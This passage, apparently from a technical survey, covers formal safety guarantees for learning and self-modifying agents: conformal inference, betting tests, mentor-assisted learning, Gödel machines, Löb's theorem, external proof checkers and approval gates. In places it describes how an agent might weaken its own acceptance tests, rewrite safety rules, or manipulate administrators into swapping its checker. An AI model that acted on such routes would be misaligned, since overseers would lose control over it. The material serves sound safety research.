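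*Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2021) does the same for the weights of a neural network, the numbers that training adjusts. In a Bayesian neural network, each weight has a probability distribution, and the controller draws new weights at every step. With Gaussian distributions, even extreme actions usually have some small probability. Lechner and colleagues therefore reject any draw in which a weight differs from its mean by more than $\epsilon$.

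Their certificate is an inductive invariant, a set of states that the system cannot leave whichever weights in the box the controller draws. They represent this set with a second neural network, which they train using the solver loop described earlier. Here a counterexample is a state in the set and a choice of weights that together lead out of it. Once the solver verifies a box, they enlarge $\epsilon$ and try again.

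They tested the method on an unstable linear system, a pendulum that the controller has to keep upright, and a vehicle that has to avoid an intruder. The systems have two or three state variables, and each controller has one hidden layer of 16 neurons. When the first layer's weights were fixed and the rest were random, the certified box reached two standard deviations either side of the mean on all three systems. When all the weights were random, it reached 0.5 standard deviations on the linear system and 1.5 on the others. Each result took between 40 seconds and 15 minutes.

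Lechner and colleagues sketch an algorithm to let the network go on learning, but did not test it. After each training step, it moves the new mean weights back into the box certified for the previous network, so the old proof covers the new network. It then certifies a new box around the new means and repeats.

In a single endless run, the new proof must also cover whatever state the system is in when the update happens. A proof that assumes the stock starts within 2 tonnes of its target doesn't cover a store that is 2.8 tonnes over on the day of the update. This problem is easy to avoid in a laboratory, where each trial begins from a known state. A learner that stays in its first box also avoids it, but this limits what it can ever learn.

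Later researchers have certified much larger systems and have extended certificates to random environments, an extension that Lechner and colleagues left for future work. Certifying a system while it learns remains difficult. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* says that current methods either need an accurate model of whatever matters for safety, need fully known dynamics, or don't scale to large problems. As one alternative, it recommends safe policy improvement, which considers every world model that fits the data and accepts a new policy only if it is an improvement under all of them. Existing versions need a lot of data and don't scale to general environments either. None of these methods comes close to covering the purchasing agent's language model.

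### Averages that hold on any data

A guarantee about averages can hold without any model of the environment. Suppose the agent predicts a range for the final price of each order, and the company wants the true price to fall outside the range 10% of the time.

Conformal prediction, the standard method, makes the range wide enough to have covered 90% of past prices. This works if past and future orders are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the data is equally likely. A change in the market breaks this assumption. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, therefore adjust the width after every prediction. Let $\alpha$ be the target error rate, $\alpha_t$ the rate that the method aims for at step $t$, and $\mathrm{err}_t$ equal to 1 if the range misses and 0 otherwise. Then

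$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t),$$

where $\gamma$ is the step size. With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.01, each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.009, which widens the next range, and each hit raises it by 0.001.

If $\alpha_t$ falls below 0, the method predicts that the price could be anything. This can't miss, so $\alpha_t$ rises again. If $\alpha_t$ goes above 1, the range is empty and is certain to miss, so $\alpha_t$ falls. It therefore always stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. Adding up the updates over $T$ rounds gives

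$$\alpha_{T+1}-\alpha_1=\gamma\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t),$$

and since the left side is bounded,

$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t-\alpha\right|\le\frac{\max\{\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1\}+\gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

If $\alpha_1$ is also 10%, the right side after 10,000 rounds is $0.91/100=0.0091$. The error rate is therefore between 9.09% and 10.91%, even if an opponent picks the prices. (The upper limit is really 10.11%, because $\alpha_t$ starts only 0.11 above its lowest possible value.)

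The proof makes no assumption about the data, but it guarantees nothing about any particular prediction. Suppose prices are easy to predict for 900 orders and the range never misses. Then $\alpha_t$ climbs to 1 and the ranges become extremely narrow. If the market then changes, the ranges can miss more than 100 times in a row before $\alpha_t$ drops below 0. After that, they are infinitely wide and useless until $\alpha_t$ recovers. A forecaster could meet the target without looking at any data, by giving an infinite range nine times out of ten and an empty one the tenth time.

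On real data the method did much better than this worst case. Gibbs and Candès used it to predict the volatility of 12 stocks and found that its error rate over two-year windows stayed close to 10%. A version with a fixed $\alpha_t$ failed badly for Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. Gibbs and Candès also show that the error rate is close to its target at most individual steps, but only if the data shift slowly and follow a particular kind of model. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) likewise describes average coverage over the stream as a weaker guarantee, for use when the data may shift arbitrarily.

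As with any long-run average, one of the roughly 1,000 permitted misses could still bankrupt the company.

### Tests that stay valid at every moment

A company that relies on an error rate will want to check it continually. An ordinary statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate has that rate only if it is run once, at a time fixed in advance. If the company repeats the test after every order and raises an alarm whenever the average is some fixed number of standard errors too high, it is certain to raise a false alarm eventually, because random fluctuations will cross any such threshold.

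Betting avoids this, as it did for the certificate monitor. To test whether the agent's chance of an error is at most 10% on every order, start with an imaginary dollar. Double it after each error and multiply it by 8/9 after each correct order. If the chance of an error is $p$, the expected multiplier is

$$2p+\tfrac89(1-p)=\tfrac89+\tfrac{10}{9}\,p,$$

which is at most 1 when $p\le 0.1$. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake ever reaches $20 is then at most 5%, however often the company looks. The test also allows the agent to change between orders, because it needs only the chance of an error to be at most 10% each time, given everything that has happened before.

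The size of the bet determines what the test can detect. If the error rate rises to 20%, the stake typically reaches $20 after about 70 orders. If the rate rises only to 12%, the stake tends to shrink and the test may never raise an alarm. Multiplying the stake by 1.2 after an error and by 44/45 after a correct order would detect the smaller change, but only after about 1,400 orders.

A long period of good performance makes the test slow to react. After 1,000 orders without an error, the original stake has shrunk to about $10^{-51}$ dollars, and an agent whose error rate then jumps to 20% can process about 2,700 more orders before the alarm. The company can fix this by starting a new test every month, as long as the permitted false-alarm chances add up to 5% (2.5% for the first test, 1.25% for the second, and so on).

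### Why trial and error leads into traps

Averages and alarms are useful only if the company survives the mistakes they count. Suppose the agent's current supplier brings in $1 a week in profit, and a rival offers an exclusive contract that nobody can cancel. The contract brings in $2 a week in world A and nothing in world B.

Let $q$ be the probability that the agent ever signs. This is the same in both worlds, because they look identical until it does. In world A the agent loses a dollar a week in the long run if it never signs, so its expected weekly loss is $1-q$ dollars. In world B it loses a dollar a week in the long run if it does sign, so its expected weekly loss is $q$ dollars. These add up to a dollar, so at least one of them is 50 cents or more, however clever the agent is and however long it runs. If we require the agent to do well in world A, it has to sign, and then it loses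 a dollar a week in world B.

This gap between a learner's results and the best achievable is called regret. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that most algorithms with a low-regret guarantee essentially try everything. The usual theory rules out lasting harm by assuming that actions have no lasting effects, that every effect is reversible, or that someone regularly resets the system. These assumptions fail if an agent signs a contract that bankrupts a company. A shield would stop the agent from signing only if the shield's model of the environment already marked the contract as dangerous.

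### Pessimism

If trying an action is too dangerous, the agent needs another source of information, such as a mentor. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that avoids unfamiliar actions and sometimes lets a mentor act instead. It has a list of possible world models, each with a probability that it updates as evidence arrives. The list may be infinite, but it must include the true model. At each step the agent does the following:

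1. It takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a threshold $\beta$, such as 95%.
2. It finds the policy with the highest expected reward in the worst of these models.
3. It hands the decision to the mentor if a random draw from its beliefs suggests that the mentor would do sufficiently better, or if the worst-case reward is zero whatever it does.

Let $E$ be an event that has never happened, such as the company's bankruptcy. The main safety theorem is that the probability that the agent itself ever causes $E$ for the first time is at most

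$$\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)} .$$

Here $\mu_E$ is a world model that makes the same predictions as the true one until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever, and $w(\mu_E)$ is its initial probability.

Until $E$ happens, no evidence can favor the true model over the twin. An inequality like the one behind the betting test shows that the true model's probability is unlikely ever to fall far below its starting value, so the twin's probability is also unlikely to do so. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the twin stays among the models that the agent considers. Any action that causes $E$ then has a worst-case reward of zero, so the agent chooses another action or turns to the mentor.

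The company never has to describe $E$. The list of models only has to contain the twin, which Cohen and Hutter ensure by including every model up to some level of computational complexity. But the required pessimism can be extreme. If the twin starts with a probability of 1 in 10,000, limiting the risk to 1% takes a $\beta$ of 0.999999. The company can't calculate the $\beta$ it needs, because it doesn't know the true model. Cohen and Hutter suggest having the mentor make every decision for a long initial period, which would raise the true model's probability.

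The agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and the probability that it asks for help tends to zero. But the theorems put no bound on how long this takes, so the agent could still ask for help frequently for centuries. Computing the agent's decisions is also intractable unless the list of models is very simple.

Another limitation is that the safety theorem covers only the action that completes the event. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads earns more reward. However pessimistic the agent is, it favours heads so consistently that an observer is certain to become 99% sure the coin is biased, which would be unlikely if the mentor made every choice. The theorem implies that, if the agent is pessimistic enough, the mentor probably makes the choice that convinces the observer. Similarly, an agent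 could bring a company to the edge of bankruptcy and leave a person to place the order that bankrupts it.

### Asking for help

Plaut and colleagues obtain explicit rates by assuming more. In their model, each step has some chance of an irreparable catastrophe, and the agent never learns what that chance was. It can ask a mentor what to do in the current situation. The agent's regret is the mentor's probability of surviving all $T$ steps minus its own.

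They also assume that similar situations call for similar actions. If the agent copies what the mentor did in a situation at distance $r$ from the current one, the risk increases by at most $Lr$, for some constant $L$.

Even this is not enough. They prove that if the share of steps on which an agent asks for help tends to zero, its worst-case regret tends to 1. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own correct action, so that asking about one section gives the agent no information about the others. Suppose there are a million steps, about 32,000 sections and 1,000 questions, with $L=1$. The agent never asks about at least 97% of the sections, and in these it guesses wrong half the time. It makes some 480,000 wrong guesses, which each add only about 0.0008% to the risk on average, but together reduce its chance of survival to about 2%. The mentor would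 have survived with certainty.

The remedy is to assume that the mentor's behaviour belongs to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn. The agent keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor's answers. It asks for help at random with a small probability, which keeps the number of mistakes low. It also asks whenever it is about to take an action that the mentor has not taken in any sufficiently similar situation, which keeps the harm from each mistake small.

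If $n$ numbers describe each situation, then, ignoring constants and logarithms,

$$\text{regret}\lesssim T^{-1/(2n+1)},\qquad \text{number of questions}\lesssim T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)} .$$

Both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question therefore tend to zero, but the share may fall very slowly. With $n=1$, the bound on it is 10% after a million steps and 1% after a trillion. Reducing the bound tenfold takes a run $10^{4n+2}$ times as long, which is $10^{42}$ times for $n=10$. These are upper bounds, so an agent may need less help in practice. However, the bound on the total number of questions keeps growing, so the company can't plan on dismissing the mentor.

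Each bound applies to a run whose length is known in advance. If the mentor is perfectly safe, the company can cover an endless run by restarting the algorithm for $T$ steps, then $2T$, then $4T$ and so on. The bound on the risk shrinks by a constant factor with each restart, again ignoring logarithms, so the sum of the bounds is finite. For $n=1$ the sum is about five times the first bound, and the company can make the first bound as small as it likes by choosing a large enough $T$.

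For a purchasing agent, the similarity assumption is the most doubtful part. Two invoices may differ by one digit in the account number, but paying one may send the money to a thief. Plaut and colleagues expect that some such assumption is unavoidable. They prove that an agent can't always avoid every mistake, and without such an assumption a single mistake can be fatal.

Their model also covers only survival, and an agent that survives may still earn very little reward. They left open whether an agent could learn to earn a high reward in an environment with irreversible actions and no resets while needing help less and less often. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that does this. Its total regret, now measured in reward, and its number of questions both grow more slowly than the length of the run.

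### When the system can enlarge its own model family

All these results depend on fixing in advance what the learner can learn. A coding agent that rewrites its own tools, memory and training procedure may change what it can learn. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) gives an exact condition under which learning guarantees still hold after such changes.

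The condition uses the VC dimension of a family of models, which is the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. For example, suppose the agent sorts suppliers into good and bad by the sign of a polynomial in a single score. A polynomial of degree $d$ can fit any labels on $d+1$ different scores. A polynomial of degree 99 can therefore fit 100 past suppliers perfectly even if their labels are random, so a perfect fit is no evidence that it will classify the next supplier correctly.

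Now suppose that the agent raises the degree whenever this improves its results on past data. If the degree has no upper limit, no amount of data is enough to guarantee accuracy. Wang and colleagues prove that learning is possible for every distribution of data exactly when the set of all models the agent could ever reach has a finite VC dimension. Limiting the VC dimension of each version separately isn't enough. A family with only one model has a VC dimension of zero, but an agent that can move through an endless series of such families may reach models that fit any data at all.

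This result concerns worst-case guarantees. Large neural networks often generalise well even though their capacity far exceeds what such guarantees allow, so an agent that breaks the condition may keep learning well, but without a guarantee of this kind. The theorem also assumes independent data from a fixed distribution, which few long deployments provide.

The condition matters for safety because people correct an AI system by giving it examples. In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026), the same researchers argue that a system with too much capacity can treat each correction as a special case. If the company objects to 20 orders, the agent might learn to avoid only those 20. They support this with theory and a small synthetic study, not with evidence from deployed systems.

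As a safeguard, Wang and colleagues propose accepting a change only if it passes two tests. The new family must stay inside a fixed larger family with VC dimension at most $K$, and the error on separate validation data must fall by at least $2\epsilon+\tau$. Here $\tau$ is a chosen margin and $\epsilon$ limits how misleading the validation data can be. For $n$ validation examples and confidence $1-\delta$, it is roughly

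$$\epsilon\approx\sqrt{\frac{K+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}} .$$

With $K=100$, a million examples and 95% confidence, $\epsilon$ is about 1%. If $\tau$ is also 1%, a change has to reduce the measured error by about three percentage points to be accepted. Every accepted change then reduces the true error by at least one point, and the confidence stays at 95% however many changes the agent proposes.

An agent that starts with a 20% error rate can therefore make at most 20 accepted changes. To continue, the company has to collect more data and raise $K$, so it gets a series of separate guarantees instead of a single lasting one. The tests must also stay fixed. Wang and colleagues warn that an agent may benefit from weakening them, and that adding another test to protect them only moves the problem to that test. They don't claim to resolve this regress.

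## Can a self-modifying system prove that its successors are safe?

Suppose the purchasing agent writes its own updates, and each version may install the next only after proving that the new version will keep to the spending limit and follow this same rule when it installs a successor. If people check that the first version does both, then by induction no version ever overspends. This seems to remove the regress that Wang and colleagues left open, because each proof also covers how the new version will install its successor.

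### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, worked this idea out in detail. A Gödel machine may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs, once it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. It works as follows:

1. The designer writes axioms that describe the hardware, the initial code, whatever is known about the environment, and a utility function, which scores how well things go.
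2. The machine runs an ordinary routine for its task, such as buying steel, alongside a proof searcher.
3. The searcher tries out small programs that generate proofs and candidate rewrites. These programs can extend a proof only with an axiom or by a fixed rule of inference, so they can't produce an invalid one.
4. The searcher looks for a "target theorem", which states that switching to the candidate at a certain time gives higher expected utility than keeping the present code.
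5. If it finds a proof before that time, it hands control to the candidate, which may replace everything, including the searcher.

The utility of keeping the present code includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later. Schmidhuber therefore concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, meaning better than waiting for any alternative. The machine can prove that a rewrite is better without calculating the utility of either choice. It may be easy to show, for example, that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the moment it takes to install.

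The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but consistent axioms can still misdescribe the world, so the guarantee depends on their being true. If they understate how often a supplier delivers late, the machine may prove that a harmful rewrite is useful. The spending limit is also safe only if the utility function penalises overspending heavily enough.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever rewrite any of its code. A Gödel machine has to ignore every improvement whose benefit it can't prove, and it is particularly hard to prove anything about successors that themselves act on proofs.

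### Löb's theorem

Let $T$ be a formal theory that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. Write $T\vdash\varphi$ for "$T$ proves $\varphi$", and $\Box_T\varphi$ for the same claim expressed as a formula inside the theory, which is possible because numbers can encode proofs. Löb's theorem, from 1955, is

$$\text{if } T\vdash(\Box_T\varphi\rightarrow\varphi),\ \text{ then } T\vdash\varphi .$$

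So, as *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) notes, $T$ can prove "if $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true" only when it already proves $\varphi$. If $\varphi$ is the false statement $0=1$, the implication amounts to "$T$ is consistent", and the theorem becomes Gödel's result that no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency.

The proof uses a sentence $\psi$ that $T$ proves to be equivalent to "if $T$ proves $\psi$, then $\varphi$". Gödel's method of self-reference supplies such a sentence. Assume that $T$ proves $\Box_T\varphi\rightarrow\varphi$, and reason inside $T$:

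1. Suppose $T$ proves $\psi$. Then $T$ also proves that it proves $\psi$, because a program can check the proof.
2. $T$ also proves "if $T$ proves $\psi$, then $\varphi$", which is equivalent to $\psi$. Together with the previous step, this means that $T$ proves $\varphi$.
3. By assumption, $\varphi$ is then true.

These steps establish "if $T$ proves $\psi$, then $\varphi$", which is $\psi$, so $T$ proves $\psi$. $T$ therefore also proves that it proves $\psi$, and $\varphi$ follows.

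The argument uses only a few general facts about "$T$ proves". *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that analogous facts hold in the standard logics of knowledge and belief used in game theory and computer science, and that these logics become inconsistent once sentences can refer to themselves. It proposes two logics that avoid the problem.

### Why the simple induction fails

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem blocks the induction over versions, and called this the Löbian obstacle. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) explains the obstacle using an agent with a safe default action, such as placing no order. A second component, which need not be trusted, may suggest a different action. The agent follows a suggestion only if it comes with a proof in $T$ that the expected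 result is at least as good as the default's.

This works for a single decision if the theorems of $T$ are true. Now suppose the suggestion is to install a successor of the same design, whose default is at least as good as the present one. The agent would have to argue:

- If the successor takes its default action, the result is good enough.
- If it takes another action, it has a proof in $T$ that the action is at least as good as its default.
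- Whatever $T$ proves is true, so the action really is at least as good.

The last step needs $T$ to prove $\Box_T\varphi\rightarrow\varphi$ for statements about the successor's actions. By Löb's theorem, $T$ would then prove that every possible action, including reckless ones, is at least as good as the default. If the designer makes this implication an axiom of $T$ for every $\varphi$, $T$ becomes inconsistent and proves everything. Without the implication, the argument fails even when the successor is an exact copy of the agent.

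The agent can't get round this by predicting each of its successor's actions. If it could predict a smarter successor in detail, it would already be as smart, so it has to reason about the successor in general terms. *New report* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarises a later paper by Fallenstein and Soares that makes this point.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes the same difficulty without any self-modification. A machine has an assistant that reasons in the same theory $T$. When the machine learns that the assistant has proved a statement, it still can't conclude that the statement is true without checking the proof line by line. The designer could solve this case by letting the machine act on "$T$ proves $\varphi$" as well as on $\varphi$, but that doesn't solve a related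 case that matters for endless runs.

Let $A(n)$ be the statement "$n$ does not encode a proof of $0=1$ in $T$". $T$ can prove that $A(n)$ is provable for every $n$, because either $n$ encodes no such proof, which a finite calculation confirms, or it does, in which case $T$ is inconsistent and proves everything. But $T$ can't prove that $A(n)$ holds for all $n$, because that statement expresses $T$'s own consistency. Similarly, an agent might prove that for every $n$ there is a proof that spending stays within the limit up to step $n$, but be unable to prove that it stays within the limit forever.

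### Too much trust is also a problem

Suppose an agent has to press a button eventually, but it doesn't matter when. Fallenstein and Soares imagine it reasoning that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that someone will press it later. The agent concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it can wait. Every later version reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button.

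The duty to answer suppliers is vulnerable to the same "procrastination paradox". An argument that relies on the next version to answer them has no ranking function, so the task can be postponed without limit.

If $T$ is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, the agent can't complete the argument for waiting, so it presses the button. The Löbian obstacle therefore also prevents this mistake, and any way around the obstacle must not reintroduce the mistake. Fallenstein and Soares report that almost the same paradox arose in a system by Christiano and co-authors that used probabilities instead of proofs.

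### Changing the logic with each version

One way around the obstacle is to give each version of the system a weaker theory than the last. Let $T_0$ be ZFC, and let $T_{n+1}$ be $T_n$ together with axioms stating that whatever $T_n$ proves is true. An agent that uses $T_7$ can justify a successor that uses $T_6$, and so on down to $T_0$, for a total of seven rewrites.

A higher starting number allows more rewrites. A company that updates its agent weekly for ten years needs about 520 rewrites and could start with $T_{520}$. But any starting number limits how many rewrites are possible, so the guarantee can be long but not unlimited.

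Fallenstein and Soares describe a more promising result for statements of the form "for every time $\ell$, $\psi(\ell)$", where a computation can settle $\psi(\ell)$ for each $\ell$. There is an infinite sequence of theories that prove only true statements, in which each $T_n$ proves that every statement of this form provable in $T_{n+1}$ is true. The index now goes up with each rewrite, so it never runs out.

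If a program can simulate the agent's environment, the spending limit has the right form: for every $\ell$, total spending up to step $\ell$ is within the limit. The requirement to answer within ten days also has this form. The result gives no assurance that the agent eventually answers, because that is a claim that some suitable time exists, which does not have the right form.

This comes close to the original hope for safety properties, but the agent still has to describe its environment in formal logic. Fallenstein and Soares call that requirement unrealistic, although they consider logic a natural tool for reasoning about a successor's source code. Someone outside the system must also accept that every theory in the sequence is sound.

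Weaver keeps a single theory but weakens what it can prove about itself. He adds a predicate, "assertible", which means that a statement has a perfect rational justification. The theory can prove that all its own theorems are assertible, but it has no general rule that assertible statements are true, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply. Weaver proves that the system is consistent if its starting arithmetic axioms are true. An agent could then rely on its successor's proofs if its designer permits it to act on assertible statements, which makes the designer responsible for the step that the agent can't justify.

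### Trust in degrees

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016) replaces proof with probability. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes for longer. If $\mathbb P_n$ gives its probabilities on day $n$ and $f(n)$ is a later day, then roughly

$$\mathbb P_n\bigl(\phi \,\big|\, \mathbb P_{f(n)}(\phi)>0.95\bigr)\gtrsim 0.95 .$$

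If the system assumes that it will later be at least 95% confident of $\phi$, it is about that confident now, even if it thinks $\phi$ is unlikely without that assumption.

Self-reference limits how precise this trust can be. Let $\phi$ be "the probability of $\phi$ on day $f(n)$ will be below 0.5". If that later probability is exactly 0.5, $\phi$ is false, so learning this should make the present probability of $\phi$ very low, not 0.5. The theorem avoids the contradiction by conditioning only on the later probability being extremely close to 0.5, in which case the present probability is about 0.5. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes this as limited-precision access to the later beliefs.

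The result shows that a reasoner can have useful confidence in its future conclusions without contradiction. But it holds only in the limit, and it concerns later beliefs of the same algorithm, not the actions of a redesigned successor. Even if it did cover successors, 95% confidence in each one would not give a lasting guarantee, because the 5% doubts would add up without limit as the number of successors grew.

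*Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers algorithms that estimate quantities from arguments weaker than proofs. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to apply to them, so such an algorithm might be able to trust itself, but investigating this properly would require a clearer picture of how the algorithm would work.

### When an agent has no reason to change itself

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) examines when an agent would have no motive to modify its later selves. In the paper's terms, a set of properties "tiles" if an agent with them isn't motivated to change them over time. The paper studies updateless decision theory, in which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it would face.

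Their simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses its responses to all situations at once. It assumes that results depend only on the agent's outward behaviour. Then, for every plan that involves self-modification, an equally good plan produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The assumption fails if, say, a supplier gives discounts only to agents that run a particular program.

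Demski and colleagues find this theorem unsatisfying because an agent that settles everything in advance never has to trust a later decision. They also prove a version for an agent that chooses one action at a time, but they have to assume that if a whole plan is at least as good as the agent's own, each action in it is also at least as good as the agent's own. They call this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" and explore narrower ones, such as that each self-modification changes the agent's response to only one situation. They describe all these results as mathematical sketches.

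A tiling theorem also applies to flawed goals. If the purchasing agent's goals omit the spending limit, the agent can overspend even if it has no motive to change those goals.

### A checker outside the system

Proof-carrying code avoids most of these difficulties. George Necula introduced it in 1997 so that a computer could safely run programs from untrusted sources. The supplier attaches a proof that the program obeys the host computer's safety rules, and the host checks the proof before running it. Checking is mechanical, even though finding the proof may be hard, so the host's operator has to trust only a small checker and the rules it applies. If someone tampers with the program, either the proof fails the check or the altered program still obeys the rules.

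*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) applies this pattern to self-modifying systems. A proposer, which may be a language model, submits a change with evidence, and a small trusted gate accepts or rejects it. Amin demonstrates this with an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) whose rule for applying functions can change while it runs. Every change needs a proof that it extends the original language without altering what existing programs do, and the proof assistant Lean checks that proof.

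The gate accepts a change that lets a number act as multiplication, so `(2 3 4)` gives 24 while `(+ 1 2)` still gives 3. It rejects a change that doubles every numerical result, because no such proof exists.

Suppose the purchasing company puts a checker for proofs in $T$ on a separate machine. The checker installs a new version of the agent only if given a proof that the version will keep to the spending limit, however much the company has already spent when that version takes over. Löb's theorem doesn't block these updates, because the checker goes through each proof itself and never has to infer that a statement is true from the fact that another system has proved it. No version has to prove anything about how its successors choose their own successors, since the checker will examine those too.

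The company, rather than the agent, now does the induction over versions. If the theorems of $T$ are true, the checker accepts only valid proofs, and nothing else can install code, then every version keeps to the limit. The company has to assume only once that $T$ is sound, no matter how many updates follow.

The same obstacle arises for some replacements of the checker. If a new checker is faster but uses the same theory, $T$ may well be able to prove that it accepts nothing the old one would reject, because this is a claim about two programs and not about truth. The company's assumption about $T$ then also covers the new checker. But $T$ still can't prove that everything the new checker accepts is *true*, and this method doesn't work for a checker with a stronger theory, so adopting one requires a new judgement from outside.

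In Amin's system, the gate's policy can change only through another gate one level up. This moves the assumption up a level without removing it, and Amin lists the proof theory of such repeated reflection as an open question.

The checker also can't help with properties that nobody can prove. No one can supply a proof that a retrained language model will choose good suppliers. For the purchasing agent, the proofs would mostly cover ordinary software around the model, such as the payment service. (A gate that relies on tests instead of proofs can consider more kinds of update, but it will sometimes approve a bad one.)

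### Can a rule inside rewritable code be permanent?

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, argue that a boundary outside a self-modifying program is logically necessary to preserve a safety rule unconditionally. They study programs that repeatedly read their own source code, simulate it for a limited number of steps, evaluate the result and output a modified version, which runs next. Their main theorem is that such a program can reach every possible source code in finitely many rewrites. If so, it can overwrite any safety rule in its source, along with the evaluator that would have blocked the change.

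The proof replaces the program's evaluator with one that accepts everything, and its modification routine with one that steps through all possible texts until it has stored the target. A final step then installs the target. This shows that the layout of the source code doesn't prevent any part of it from being rewritten, but not that a particular program will ever make the rewrite. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a real evaluator restricts which rewrites happen, but maintain that it doesn't restrict which ones are reachable in principle.

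Their definitions don't support that reading. The evaluator and the modification routine stored in the source determine the next version, so each program has exactly one successor. A routine that always returns the source unchanged satisfies the definition, and a program with it keeps all its rules forever.

A less trivial program could accept only changes that leave the text of both its spending rule and its acceptance test unchanged. By induction, every later version contains both. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the program only compares text and doesn't rely on a proof.

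Preserving the text of a rule doesn't preserve its effect, however. A new version could keep the spending rule but add a second payment routine that bypasses it. To prevent this, the test would have to establish what the new code does, which again requires proofs or severe restrictions on the changes it accepts. A bug in any part of the program that can write to the source could also destroy an internal test.

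Nobody can analyse a language-model agent thoroughly enough to rule that out, so Zhang and colleagues are right to recommend an outside boundary for such systems. A rule inside the program will not necessarily disappear, but an outside boundary is better because it makes the trusted base much smaller.

They also describe human and institutional oversight as the only such boundary at present, although their formal result allows hardware or a separate runtime system to serve as one. A separate machine that holds the only password for installing code would qualify, provided the agent can't get people to change the machine. Demski and colleagues warn that a system might remove its safeguards by manipulating humans instead of editing its own code. If the purchasing agent can persuade an administrator to install a different checker, it effectively has write access to the checker.

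## How much improvement can an imperfect approval test allow?

Nobody can prove that a retrained language model will choose good suppliers, so the purchasing company has to decide from test results whether to install it. An approval gate based on tests sometimes accepts an unsafe change and sometimes rejects a safe one. Let $\delta_n$ be the chance that the gate accepts the $n$th proposed change if the change is unsafe, and $t_n$ the chance that it accepts the change if it is safe.

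Scrivens sets two conditions for a gate that operates for ever:

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\delta_n<\infty\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}t_n=\infty .$$

The finite sum leaves a positive chance that the gate never accepts an unsafe change. The infinite sum means that the gate never stops accepting safe changes, which Scrivens counts as improvements. A gate can meet the first condition by rejecting everything or the second by accepting everything, but meeting both is hard.

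Scrivens at one point says the first condition makes the system "almost surely safe". That is too strong, because the chance of lasting safety may still be far below one.

### Why the two rates are linked

A gate decides from some evidence $x$, such as a test score. Let $p_+$ be the probability density of this evidence for safe changes and $p_-$ the density for unsafe ones. If the gate accepts whenever $x$ lies in a region $A$, then

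$$\delta=\int_A p_-\,dx,\qquad t=\int_A p_+\,dx=\int_A \frac{p_+}{p_-}\,p_-\,dx .$$

The ratio $p_+/p_-$ measures how strongly the evidence favours safety. Scrivens assumes that the two distributions overlap, so that no evidence a safe change could produce rules out an unsafe one. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

$$t\le\sqrt{\int\Bigl(\frac{p_+}{p_-}\Bigr)^2p_-\,dx}\;\cdot\sqrt{\delta}.$$

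Suppose the scores of safe and unsafe changes are both Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and safe changes score one point higher on average. The first factor is then $\sqrt e$, or about 1.65. A gate that accepts one in a million unsafe changes can therefore accept at most 0.165% of the safe ones.

Hölder's inequality, which generalises Cauchy–Schwarz, gives $t\le C\delta^{\beta}$ for other exponents $\beta$ below 1. The constant $C$ depends on $\beta$ and on how much the distributions overlap. In the Gaussian example, $\beta=2/3$ gives $C=e$.

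Now suppose the risk falls as a power of the step number, $\delta_n=c/n^p$ with $p>1$. Then

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} t_n\le C\,c^{\beta}\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{n^{p\beta}},$$

which is finite whenever $p\beta>1$. Gaussian scores always allow a $\beta$ large enough for this, and Scrivens's theorem covers any other distributions that do. Such a gate accepts only finitely many safe changes and then, in effect, stops the system from improving. With the retraining schedule used earlier, $\delta_n=0.01/n^2$, the bound is below one half. Even if every proposal were safe, the gate would accept less than half a change on average over its entire endless run.

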